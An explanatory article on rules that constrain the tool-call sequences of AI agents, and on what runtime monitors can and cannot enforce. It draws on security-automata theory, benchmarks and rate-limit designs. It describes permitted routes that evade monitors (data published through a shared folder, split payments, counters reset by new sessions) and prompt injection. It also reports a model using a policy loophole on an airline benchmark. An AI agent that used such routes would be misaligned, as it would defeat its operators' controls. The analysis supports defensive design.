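# Rules on the action sequences of AI agents, and how well they withstand workarounds

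## What sequence rules are and how they can fail

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a request to a program outside the model, such as a request to send an email, read a table or pay an invoice. Companies give agents access to mailboxes, customer databases and bank accounts, and use rules on tool calls to limit what the agents do there. Some rules apply to a single call, such as a ban on payments above a certain sum. Sequence rules restrict a call based on the calls that came before it, such as a ban on sending email outside the company once the agent has read customer records. The value of a sequence rule depends on how often an agent can obey it and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent, and on how often it blocks harmless work.

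### The loop, the trace and the monitor

In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A user states a goal in plain language. The model receives the goal and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a request that names one tool and fills in its arguments, such as a recipient and a message text. A program outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model uses that result to choose its next call, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a request.

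*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something, for example by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. Either the developer sets the order of the calls in advance, or the model chooses it as it goes. Letting the model choose makes agents useful but also hard to authorise. In a conventional distributed system, programmers fix the pattern of calls in code, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out. An agent composes the pattern at run time from text that mixes instructions with tool output. Different paths to the same goal may involve different data and have different effects on the outside world, so approving one path does not mean approving the others.

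An agent's trace is the ordered record of its tool calls and their results. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) also includes the messages between user and agent. The trace excludes the model's internal reasoning, which the paper's monitors neither read nor constrain.

A monitor is a program outside the model that checks each proposed tool call against the rules before the call runs. It can allow the call, deny it, or ask a person. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works this way. Its deny rules take precedence over its ask rules, and its ask rules over its allow rules, so a broad ban overrides any narrower permission. Anthropic stresses in the documentation that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. Instructions in the prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows.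 A model can misread, forget or reason its way past a rule that is only written down for it to follow, but it can get around a monitor only by finding a sequence of calls that the monitor allows.

### Rules on one call and rules on a history

A per-call rule judges a proposed call *c* on its own, so its verdict is a function *f*(*c*). A sequence rule also considers *h*, the trace of what happened before, so its verdict is *f*(*c*, *h*) and the same call can pass after one history and fail after another. Cedar, a rule language from Amazon's cloud division AWS, uses per-call rules. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the same request always gets the same answer in Cedar, whatever happened before it. AWS built a second language, Dogwood, because the constraints teams want often concern the sequence of calls.

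An allowlist is the simplest per-call rule. If the agent may email only addresses in the company directory, the monitor can check each email without remembering earlier actions. A rate limit of twenty emails an hour requires a little memory, because the monitor has to count. A rule can also require an earlier step. If the agent may delete a file only after a manager has approved the deletion, the monitor has to search past events for that approval. A rule can also forbid one action once another has happened, such as "no external email after reading customer records".

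Kekatos and colleagues give an example of a required step. Their rule forbids any risky action, such as a deletion or an export, without an earlier approval in the same run. In one recorded run, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, confirms the deletion and then deletes. This follows the rule because the confirmation comes first. In another run, the agent breaks the rule by exporting data with no approval anywhere in the run. In its generic form, the rule checks only that some approval occurred earlier in the run, so permission to delete one file would also cover the deletion of a different one. A stricter version requires approval for the specific object.

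Sequence rules take history into account because the danger of a call often depends on facts outside it, which simpler per-call rules miss. Kekatos and colleagues observe that a transfer is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. Neither fact appears in the request. Yet they find that typical guardrails inspect only the pending call and, at most, a flag set earlier in the session. A session is the stretch of activity whose history the monitor treats as one record, and no sequence rule can respond to events missing from that record. What a monitor can enforce in principle with a complete record can be determined mathematically.

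### An office agent with two rules

Suppose a small firm runs an office agent with five abilities. It can read customer records, write to a shared folder, publish that folder on the web, send email outside the firm, and pay invoices. The firm's monitor enforces two rules:

1. No external email after reading customer records.
2. No transfer above $1,000.

The email rule is a sequence rule, and the transfer rule is a per-call rule. Suppose the agent emails a supplier, reads a customer's record, and then pays a $300 invoice. The monitor allows all three calls. The email complies with the email rule because the agent sent it before reading the record. If the agent then proposes a second email to the same supplier, the monitor denies it, even if the message is about printer paper, because the rule depends on the order of the calls and the monitor does not examine the message's contents.

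Pressure on these rules can come from an outsider, the user or the agent itself. An outsider can plant text where the agent will read it to make the agent act for him, which security researchers call prompt injection. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a sentence telling the agent to pass on the customer list. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to the fact that language models operate on text and have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Kim and colleagues regard this attacker as highly realistic, though the most constrained because he cannot address the agent directly. The attack can also work without an instruction, for example if the agent copies a false account number from a plausible invoice into a payment.

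A malicious user has an easier time because she gives the agent its task. She might be an employee who is leaving for a competitor and wants to take the customer list with her.

However, a workaround doesn't require an attacker. Suppose a manager asks the agent to get some customer figures to the firm's outside auditor by noon. The agent reads the records and proposes the email, but the monitor denies it. The agent still has its goal and four other tools it could try. The threat models in the survey by Kim and colleagues all involve an attacker (including one who tampers with the model or its memory from inside), so they don't cover an agent that works around a rule in good faith. The monitor only receives requests in order, whoever is behind them, so a sequence that gets past it when the agent is trying to help the auditor would also get past it when a thief is stealing the data.

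### Permitted routes and over-blocking

A permitted route is a sequence that breaks no rule yet reaches the outcome the rule's author wanted to prevent. For example, the office agent can read the customer records, write them to the shared folder and publish the folder. The monitor allows every call because no email leaves the firm, but the customer data are now on the open web. Under the transfer rule, a fraudulent supplier who cannot get $1,800 in one payment can get it in two payments of $900. Cumulative limits, which cap the running total, address this weakness.

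The obvious repair is to forbid publishing after reading as well, which closes one route. Others may remain, depending on what the tools can do, and the person writing the rule may not think of them all. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and can process them either locally or through a hosted service. If it uses the service, it discloses the records to another party before sending the report to anyone. A firm that takes "leaving the building" to mean email and web pages would miss this disclosure.

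Rules that match the text of a command have a simpler version of the same problem. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against a shell program (one that the agent runs by typing a command) covers the way the agent usually invokes it. The rule can miss the same program invoked another way, so Anthropic tells users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary around the program.

The opposite failure is over-blocking, in which a rule stops harmless work. Even a routine request can cause it here. Suppose a customer writes to ask when her order will arrive. To answer, the agent has to read her record and then send an email outside the firm. The email rule forbids that sequence, even though only the customer would learn anything from the reply. Answering customers is presumably much of what the firm wanted the agent to do. The transfer rule also blocks payment of a genuine $1,200 rent invoice.

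The firm could change the verdict from "deny" to "ask a person". The rent payment and the reply to the customer could then go through, but someone would have to approve each one. That is reasonable if the question comes up twice a week, but if it comes up with every customer query, the assistant cannot work unattended.

The usual measure of over-blocking in recorded runs is the benign firing rate, the share of harmless runs on which at least one rule fires. Kekatos and colleagues call it a proxy. A recording shows where a rule would have interrupted the agent, but not whether the agent would then have failed or finished the task another way. Finding that out requires running the agent again with the monitor in place.

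Reducing one of these failures also tends to increase the other. Every ban that the firm adds to close a permitted route will also block some legitimate work, such as publishing the weekly price list on a Friday when the agent has already read a customer record that morning. A rule set that blocks everything has no permitted routes, so a figure for one failure is of little use without the figure for the other.

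### AgentDojo and τ-bench

Measuring either failure requires tasks, tools and a way to score outcomes. Two public test environments provide much of this, but they score different things.

AgentDojo tests agents against planted text in four simulated environments, which Debenedetti and colleagues built: a workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each holds invented data that the tools can read and change. A security case pairs a user task, such as paying the bill in a certain file, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, in an email or document the agent has to read for the user's task. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases (40×6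 for the workspace, 21×5 for Slack, 20×7 for travel and 16×9 for the bank). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number above 900.

When a run ends, ordinary code checks the state of the environment, such as whether the money arrived in the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because planted text that had hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge. Attack success is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo also reports benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present, and utility under attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task correctly with no adversarial side effects. The "security" label in the published logs is easy to misread, because "true" means that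 the attack worked.

In 2024 the models tested solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without any attack, and attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. Those models are long out of date, but the paper's cautions about the measure still apply. A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean an agent is safe, because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the planted text had influenced them. Debenedetti and colleagues also consider it extremely easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack but fails against an attacker who adapts. This second caution is the important one for sequence rules. The measure does count an attack that succeeds by a permitted route, since the code checks only the outcome. But a planted instruction written without the rule in mind isn't designed to find such a route, so a low success rate for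 it doesn't show how many of these routes exist.

τ-bench has no attacker. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, put the agent in the position of a customer-service worker for a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the company's database, while a second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. The tools themselves enforce part of the policy. They reject a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, for example. Other parts, such as the baggage allowances for different classes of passenger, exist only as text, and it is up to the agent to apply them.

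An attempt succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. Yao and colleagues also measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. With *c* successes in *n* trials, the estimate for one task is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but under 25% when all eight attempts had to succeed.

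A high task success score is only limited evidence that an agent follows rules. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent may return an item without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation. This skips a step the policy requires, but no check of the final state can detect it because the database still ends up correct. They also ran the agents with the policy text removed. GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, where common sense covers most of what the policy demands, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary. The airline tasks are therefore the better test of whether an agent follows rules, although Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the original airline set lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults in grading or specification.

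The benchmark has since grown. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gave the simulated customer its own tools and added a telecom setting. *𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company behind the series, corrects many of the older tasks and adds banking tasks that draw on 698 internal documents. At the benchmark's release, the best model succeeded on the banking tasks about 25% of the time.

The airline tasks in τ²-bench also produced a permitted route that no researcher had planned. The written policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings but lets any passenger change cabin class. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the technical report that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic describes how the model upgraded the customer to a higher class and then changed the flights, "a policy-compliant path to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". The correct response in the benchmark was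 a refusal, so these runs were scored as failures, but that scoring is debatable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the same manoeuvre as legitimate problem solving. An airline that sells flexibility as part of a more expensive fare might agree, since the customer pays for the upgrade, but one that wanted basic economy passengers to keep their original flights would not. The sequence of calls is identical in both cases, so whether it is a permitted route or good service depends on the purpose of the rule. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loophole when the policy text stated that purpose outright and ruled out any path to a modification.

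## What a monitor of action sequences can enforce in theory

Most of the theory of monitors is older than language models. It applies to any program whose steps a second program can check before they happen, including an agent that acts through tool calls.

### Watching and halting

The central result comes from Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*. He considered monitors that watch a program one step at a time and terminate it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor can use the history and the proposed step. It has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done with other inputs. From this Schneider derived three conditions that any enforceable rule must meet:

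1. Whether a run obeys the rule depends on that run alone.
2. Once the beginning of a run has broken the rule, no continuation can mend it.
3. A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three is a safety property. Any run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. Formally, let *P* be the set of acceptable runs. *P* is a safety property if every run σ outside *P* has a finite beginning σ[..*i*] such that σ[..*i*]τ lies outside *P* for every continuation τ.

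The office agent's email rule qualifies, because a trace breaks it as soon as the agent sends the forbidden email. "Every customer query gets an answer" does not, because the agent might still reply at its next step, however long the customer has waited. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a payment: a monitor can stop him from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make him deliver it. A halting monitor can therefore enforce a required step before a dangerous one, such as approval before a deletion, but cannot guarantee a required step afterwards, such as a notice to the customer whose record the agent deleted.

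*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this theory to tool calls. When a rule requires a later response, the system treats the rule as undecided while the session runs and records a failure only if the session ends without the response. For safety properties, the paper proves that a live monitor and a replay of the finished log give the same result on whether the trace broke the rule.

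Schneider describes a monitor as a security automaton, which consists of some states, a starting state and a list of permitted moves between states. His first drawing shows a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which is almost the office firm's email rule. With four of the office agent's actions it looks like this:

```
                     read records
   NOT YET READ  ------------------->  HAS READ

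   allowed here:                       allowed here:
   read, write, publish, email         read, write, publish
```

The monitor starts in the left-hand state. The first read moves it to the right-hand state, and no arrow leads back. The right-hand state has no move for sending an email, so the monitor refuses any email proposed there. This monitor needs to store only whether a read has happened, however long the session lasts. Other rules need more memory. For example, a cap on total payments needs a running sum. Schneider expected practical policies to need only modest amounts of memory. An operator can also run several automata side by side and allow a call only if every automaton has a move for it, so the firm can write its rules separately.

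The guarantee holds only if the monitor receives every relevant step and can stop the program, and the program cannot tamper with the monitor. The labels on the arrows must also match the actions the rule's author has in mind. Schneider warns that his automaton captures "no messages after reading a file" only if its definition of sending covers every way to send a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The office firm's definition omits publishing a shared folder, which also sends data out.

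Agent monitors usually deny a call and let the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitors terminate the program. Schneider shows that letting a monitor notify the program instead of halting it does not enlarge the class of enforceable rules. The difference is large in practice, because an agent can propose another action after a denial.

### Monitors that edit, and events they cannot stop

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can do both. A good monitor of any kind must be sound, meaning that whatever it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule.

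These extra powers don't help if the monitor has to pass on each acceptable action before it considers the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that all four kinds of monitor then enforce exactly the safety properties, provided the program can take its actions in any order. Other rules can be broken partway through a run and still be satisfied by the end. The monitor must pass on the actions up to that point unchanged, because otherwise it would alter runs that go on to satisfy the rule. But the program may stop there and leave the rule broken, so the monitor can't enforce it.

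A monitor that can delay actions can enforce many more properties. An edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs by withholding actions until the sequence so far is acceptable, then releasing them. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where a customer who takes some apples must pay for the same number. The automaton withholds the action of taking the apples until the customer pays, then releases both actions together.

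Holding back actions for a later check works badly for agents. Ligatti and colleagues note that step-by-step release is usually the right standard for interactive programs, which need a return value before they can continue. An agent needs one at almost every step, because the model reads the result of each call before choosing the next. If a monitor withholds a database query, for example, the agent can't carry on. The monitor could hold outgoing emails in a queue until the end of the session, as long as the agent's next step doesn't depend on a reply. This would delay the emails but let the monitor check the complete trace before sending them.

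The proviso about order also matters. An agent whose model picks its calls freely is close to a program that can do anything in any order, but a monitor can enforce more when a developer fixes part of the order in code. For example, if the code closes every open file on exit, the monitor can allow a file to be open before then, since it will be closed later.

Some events are beyond any monitor's control. Schneider had already noticed that a hard deadline is a safety property which no monitor can enforce, because no monitor can stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, build this into the theory by dividing actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

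- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, unless the system stops first.

A monitor can enforce the login rule because, although it cannot prevent the failure or the passage of time, it can block the next login until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce the delivery rule, because a tick of the clock breaks that rule and the monitor cannot stop the clock. Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, but only the login rule meets Basin and colleagues' stricter condition that every violation can be traced to a step the monitor could have prevented. For rules that a finite automaton can express, an algorithm can decide in advance whether this condition holds, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient general method is known for problems in that class.

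Such events are common because agents work alongside people. Suppose an employee of the office firm can publish the shared folder by hand. The monitor cannot stop the employee, so to enforce a rule that customer data must never appear in a published folder, it has to deny the agent's earlier write to the folder. It then also denies writes to folders that nobody was going to publish.

### Why one trace cannot show a leak

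The firm wants nobody outside to learn anything from the customer records, and the email rule is only a means to that aim. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows that the aim and the rule are different kinds of requirement. A rule such as "no network write after a file read" defines a set of acceptable traces, and a monitor can check whether a single trace belongs to that set. An aim such as "the secret does not influence the output" is a condition on the whole set of traces that a system can produce.

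Their example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and chooses among the three without regard to the secret. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs are independent of the secret, because it can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. An observer who receives a 1 therefore can't tell whether it is the secret or an arbitrary 1. A replacement system that always outputs the secret violates the policy. Both systems can produce a run in which the secret and the output are both 1, so no check of that run alone can give the right verdict on both systems.

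The same problem can arise when the office agent reads the customer records and then emails a supplier to order 500 boxes. The supplier learns roughly how many orders the firm expects if the agent worked out the number from the customer list, but learns nothing about the customers if the agent would have ordered 500 whatever the records contained. The trace can be the same in both cases, which differ in what the agent would have done with other records.

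Clarkson and Schneider call a condition of this kind a hyperproperty. Formally it is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is a member. One version, observational determinism, takes any two possible runs *t* and *t*′ of a system *T*:

∀ *t*, *t*′ ∈ *T*: *t*[0] =ₗ *t*′[0] ⟹ *t* ≈ₗ *t*′

If the two runs look the same to an outsider at the start, they must look the same throughout. A language model that picks its words partly at random would fail this requirement even if it never touched the records, so a usable version for agents would have to compare how likely each output is. Clarkson and Schneider found that every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty. They did not prove this for all information-flow policies because there is no agreed definition of information flow.

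*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the logics and monitoring algorithms since developed for such conditions. All of them have to compare several executions, but an operator normally has only the current one. The operator could rerun the agent with altered inputs and compare the results. According to Xiao and colleagues, the prompt-injection defence MELON does this by repeating the run with the user's request masked. Comparing two runs can expose an influence, but it cannot rule one out for all the other inputs the agent might have received.

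An ordinary monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a rule stricter than the real aim. Schneider points out that all monitors claimed to prevent information flow do this. Any safety property that implies the aim will work, even one that forbids every action, but the stricter rule also blocks harmless actions. To guarantee that nothing leaks, it would have to deny every action visible outside the firm once the agent has read a record. The office email rule is a poor substitute because it blocks the harmless email about printer paper and misses the leak through the published folder. Systems that label data and track the labels approximate the aim more closely.

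### The gap between a rule and the harm

These ideas give permitted routes an exact definition. Let *A* be the set of traces that the rule allows. Let *o*(*t*) be the outcome of a trace *t*, and let *H* be the set of outcomes that the rule's author wanted to prevent. The gap is the set

*G* = { *t* ∈ *A* : *o*(*t*) ∈ *H* },

which contains every allowed trace that ends in the harm. Each member is a permitted route. Over-blocking is the set of traces outside *A* whose outcomes lie outside *H*.

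A perfect monitor keeps every trace inside *A* but does not change the size of *G*. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked each tool call against ordering rules on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. The share of runs that followed the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly more tasks. Kamath and colleagues report no harm under adversarial prompts, but the case they describe in detail, a customer pressing for a refund to the wrong account, is an outright breach. A monitor that perfectly enforced the airline's written policy would presumably have allowed Claude Opus 4.5's manoeuvre with the basic economy ticket.

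In this example, the office agent has four actions: read records, write to folder, publish folder and external email. The rule "no external email after reading records" allows 54 of the 4³ = 64 possible three-step sequences. If the agent never reads records, it has three choices at each step, which gives 3³ = 27 sequences. If it does read them, it has three choices at each step before the first read (anything but a read) and three at each step after it (anything but an email). This gives 3² = 9 sequences for each of the three possible positions of the first read, so the total is 27 + 3×9 = 54. For *n* steps, the rule allows 3ⁿ + *n*×3ⁿ⁻¹ sequences.

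A sequence now counts as harmful if the agent reads records, later writes to the folder and later still publishes the folder, even if it takes other actions in between. The only harmful sequence among the allowed three-step sequences is read, write, publish. Four steps leave room for one extra action, and ten of the allowed four-step sequences are harmful.

| Steps | All sequences | Allowed by the rule | Allowed and harmful | Harmful share of allowed |
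|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 54 | 1 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 256 | 189 | 10 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 255,879 | 85,900 | 33.6% |

The table shows that a rule that looks strict over a few steps can allow a great deal over a long session. The shares are not probabilities of harm, because agents don't choose their actions at random. An attacker needs only one harmful sequence, and an agent with an ordinary task may never produce any.

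If the ban also covers publishing after a read, the number of allowed three-step sequences falls from 54 to 46. Of the eight newly banned sequences, one is harmful and seven are harmless, such as publishing a folder that the agent filled before it read any record. With four steps, the ban removes all ten harmful sequences and 33 harmless ones.

A more careful repair denies publication only after a read followed by a write. An automaton with three states can enforce this rule and block exactly the harmful sequences, because the example defines harm as a pattern of calls. In a real office, the agent might read a customer's record, write the lunch menu to the folder and publish the menu. The repaired rule would block this even though the menu contains no customer data, because the order of the calls does not show what the menu contains.

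Adding a tool can increase the number of harmful sequences the rule allows, even if the rule doesn't change. Suppose the firm gives the agent a fifth action that sends text to a hosted translation service, and treats any use of it after a read as a disclosure. The rule now allows 112 of the 125 three-step sequences, and 12 of those are harmful, up from one. The shortest permitted route to a disclosure has also shrunk to two steps. This happens because the rule lists only what is forbidden, so it allows any new action by default. An allowlist of tools would have denied the translation service until someone approved it, but it would also have blocked harmless translations in the meantime.

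### The Chinese Wall

History rules are much older than AI agents, and one of the best known comes from finance. A market analyst who has seen an oil company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a formal model. Each file belongs to a company's dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a class. An analyst may open a file if he has already opened files from the same company, or if he has opened none from any company in that class.

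An analyst may start with the files of either Oil Company A or Oil Company B, but once he opens one company's files, the system blocks him from the other's. He may still open the files of Bank A. A fixed table of permissions cannot express this rule, because what the analyst may open depends on what he has already read. Brewer and Nash show this with the example of a colleague who falls ill. Before the analyst can take over her clients, someone has to know which files he has already read.

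Brewer and Nash also found that data can leak without breaking the reading rule. Suppose one analyst has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and another to Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies oil data into the bank's files, the second can read it there. The office agent's shared folder allows the same kind of leak. Brewer and Nash prevented it by adding a rule that an analyst may write to a company's dataset only if he cannot read another company's confidential data. They then proved that confidential data stay within their own company's dataset. But the added rule greatly restricts writing. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, observed that a user of the model can get write access to only one object, and only early on.

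The proof relies on conditions that are easier to meet in a bank's filing system than in an agent's environment. Every file must be labelled with its company and its class. A customer database may have such labels, but a mailbox rarely does, and a single email thread can mention three competitors. Brewer and Nash also let disguised data move freely, assuming that someone can disguise it well enough to hide the company's identity, but an agent's summary of a confidential file isn't guaranteed to hide it.

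The monitor must also keep a single history for each person. Brewer and Nash warn that if the system kept a separate history for each process, a user could read both competitors' files by opening them through different processes. Similarly, if the monitor starts a new history with each conversation, an employee can have the agent summarise Oil Company A's files in the morning and Oil Company B's in the afternoon. Unlike the analyst, an agent without stored memory starts each session with no knowledge of the earlier files, but the employee has still read both summaries.

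A firm could meet most of these conditions by giving each client a separate store, labeling every file and keeping a history for each user, but a general office assistant with access to everyone's mail does not meet most of them.

### The tracker

In the Chinese Wall, the forbidden data sit in a file that can be labelled. Statistical databases are harder to protect, because a user can work out a forbidden answer from several permitted ones. Such a database reports counts and totals for groups but is meant to keep each individual's record confidential. A common safeguard was to refuse questions about groups that were too small. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that a user can almost always get the refused answer anyway, using formulas they called trackers.

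The simplest kind needs only subtraction. Suppose the office agent has a statistics tool that refuses questions about fewer than five customers. The firm has 40 customers in Boston, and exactly one of them is a dentist. A question about dentists in Boston covers one person, so the tool refuses it. A question about all Boston customers covers 40 people and returns total spending of $90,000. A question about Boston customers who are not dentists covers 39 and returns $88,200. The dentist spent $1,800. If *q* is the total for a group, the calculation is

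*q*(Boston and dentist) = *q*(Boston) − *q*(Boston and not dentist).

Both permitted questions are well above the limit, and raising the limit to 20 would make no difference. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that every innocuous statistic keeps small traces of the data behind it, and that someone who correlates enough of these statistics can infer facts about an individual.

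A monitor that keeps a record of earlier questions has a better chance than one that judges each question alone. *Secure Databases* (1979) criticises the access controls of its day because even those that tracked where data came from kept no history of the information already given out. But a list of past calls is not enough to catch the subtraction. The monitor would also have to record which customers each answer covered, work out what the answers imply together, and allow for what the user already knows, such as that only one Boston customer is a dentist. Denning wrote in a separate paper that, with few exceptions, the controls researchers had proposed were either easy to circumvent or impractical to implement. Adding noise to the data helps, but it makes the statistics less accurate for everyone.

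The subtraction assumes that the user can define groups freely, that the answers are exact, and that the data don't change between questions. All three conditions usually hold for an agent with a general query tool, and the agent may do the subtraction without any attacker involved. If it is asked to compare dentists with other customers town by town and the tool refuses to give one figure, it could ask the two permitted questions and work out the missing figure from the answers. A tool that offers only a few fixed reports removes most of the freedom to define groups, although two fixed reports can still overlap in a way that reveals a withheld figure. If the agent asks its two questions in separate sessions and the monitor starts each session with an empty history, no record that the monitor checks will contain both answers.

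## What rate limits and cumulative limits bound

To enforce a rate limit or a cumulative limit, a monitor only has to keep a count of calls or a running total of dollars or records, which is much simpler than tracking what past answers imply. An operator can set either kind of limit without knowing which sequences of calls are dangerous. The guarantee each limit provides depends on details that are easy to overlook, starting with how the monitor measures time.

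### Windows and buckets

A fixed-window limit divides time into periods, such as clock hours, and resets its count at the start of each. If the limit is *N* calls per window, an agent can make *N* calls in the last seconds of one window and *N* more in the first seconds of the next. Both windows stay within the limit, but 2*N* calls get through almost at once. The software company Appwrite gives the example of a limit of 100 requests a minute that lets 200 through within a couple of seconds. A span no longer than one window can't contain more than 2*N* calls, because it overlaps at most two windows.

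A sliding window counts the calls in the period that ends now, so with a one-hour window, a call made at 10:50 still counts at 11:49. If the monitor stores the time of every call, it can ensure that no span of that length contains more than *N* calls. Storing these times takes a lot of space for a large web service. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes an estimate that the network company Cloudflare uses instead. It needs only the counts for the current and previous minute, and assumes that the previous minute's requests were evenly spread. If a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one, three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5. Another request now would raise it to 50.5, which exceeds a limit of 50.

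In an analysis of 400 million requests, Desgats found that this method wrongly allowed or blocked only 0.003% of them. A caller who knows the formula could get far more requests past the limit. If he makes all 50 of his allowed requests in the last second of one minute, the estimate counts them as if they were spread evenly over that minute, so he can make about 49 more before the next minute ends. Most agents make few enough calls that a monitor can store the exact times instead of estimating.

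A token bucket works differently. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a notional bucket that holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens per unit of time, with any overflow lost. Each call removes one token, and a call that finds the bucket empty breaks the limit. (These tokens have nothing to do with the units of text that language models process.) In any period of length *t*, the monitor then allows at most

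*b* + *r*·*t*

calls. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens when the period starts and gains at most *r*·*t* during it, and every call uses one up.

The table gives the worst case for each method when an operator sets it to 30 calls an hour.

| Method | Most calls within one minute | Most calls within any 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 60 | 60 |
| Sliding window, exact times | 30 | 30 |
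| Sliding window, Cloudflare's estimate | 30 | 59 |
| Token bucket, *b* = 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Token bucket, *b* = 30 | 30 | 60 |

A small bucket is best for limiting bursts, but recording the exact time of each action is best if the hourly limit has to hold. An operator can also run two buckets together, one to limit bursts and one to limit the long-run average rate.

### How fast, and what kind of harm

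Suppose the office agent can read 100 customer records per call and make 30 calls an hour, and the firm has 50,000 customers. Reading the whole table requires 500 calls, which take 16 hours and 40 minutes. An agent that starts at 5 p.m. on Friday finishes before 10 a.m. on Saturday without breaking the limit.

If no single call can do more than *m* units of harm, a token bucket caps the harm in time *t* at *m*(*b* + *r*·*t*). This cap grows as long as the agent keeps running, so a rate limit only gives people more time to notice. Cutting the rate to 10 calls an hour would stretch the theft to 50 hours, but the agent could still finish it over a weekend. The lower limit would also stop the agent from looking up an eleventh customer's order in a busy hour.

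The size of *m* often matters more than the rate. If the query tool can return the whole table, the theft takes one call. An irreversible deletion also takes one call, so no rate limit above zero prevents it. The firm needs another rule for deletions, such as requiring a manager's approval.

Limiting the number of records read, instead of the number of calls, slows the theft. Under a cap of 2,000 records a day, reading the whole table takes 25 days, while an agent that answers a hundred customers a day stays well below the cap. But the cap would also stop the agent from preparing a yearly mailing to every customer.

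A cumulative limit that resets every day is a rate limit on records, so the agent can eventually read all of them. If the limit is 2,000 records and resets at midnight, it also has the weakness of a fixed window, since the agent can read 2,000 records at 11:59 p.m. and 2,000 more two minutes later. To bound the total number of records the agent reads, the count must keep running until a person resets it.

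### Splitting, and whose calls the counter adds up

Under the office firm's cap of $1,000 per transfer, the thief can take $10,000 in ten transfers without breaking the rule. A daily limit of $2,000 blocks the third transfer each day, so the theft takes five days and the firm's bookkeeper has some chance of noticing it.

This works only if a single counter covers all of an owner's sessions and agents. If the monitor keeps a separate total for each session, five sessions on the same afternoon can move the $10,000. In general, *n* separate counters with a limit of *L* each allow a total of *nL*. Buckets add up in the same way. According to *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, *N* flows that each obey a rate *r* and a capacity *B* can reach a combined rate of *Nr* and a combined capacity of *NB*.

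AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for the company's sequence rules, warns customers about this gap. An AWS rate limit counts only the events of one session, and a new session starts a new count. The program that sends the agent's requests supplies the session ID, so the model itself may be unable to change it. But many programs open a new session for each conversation, so anyone who can start another conversation gets another allowance.

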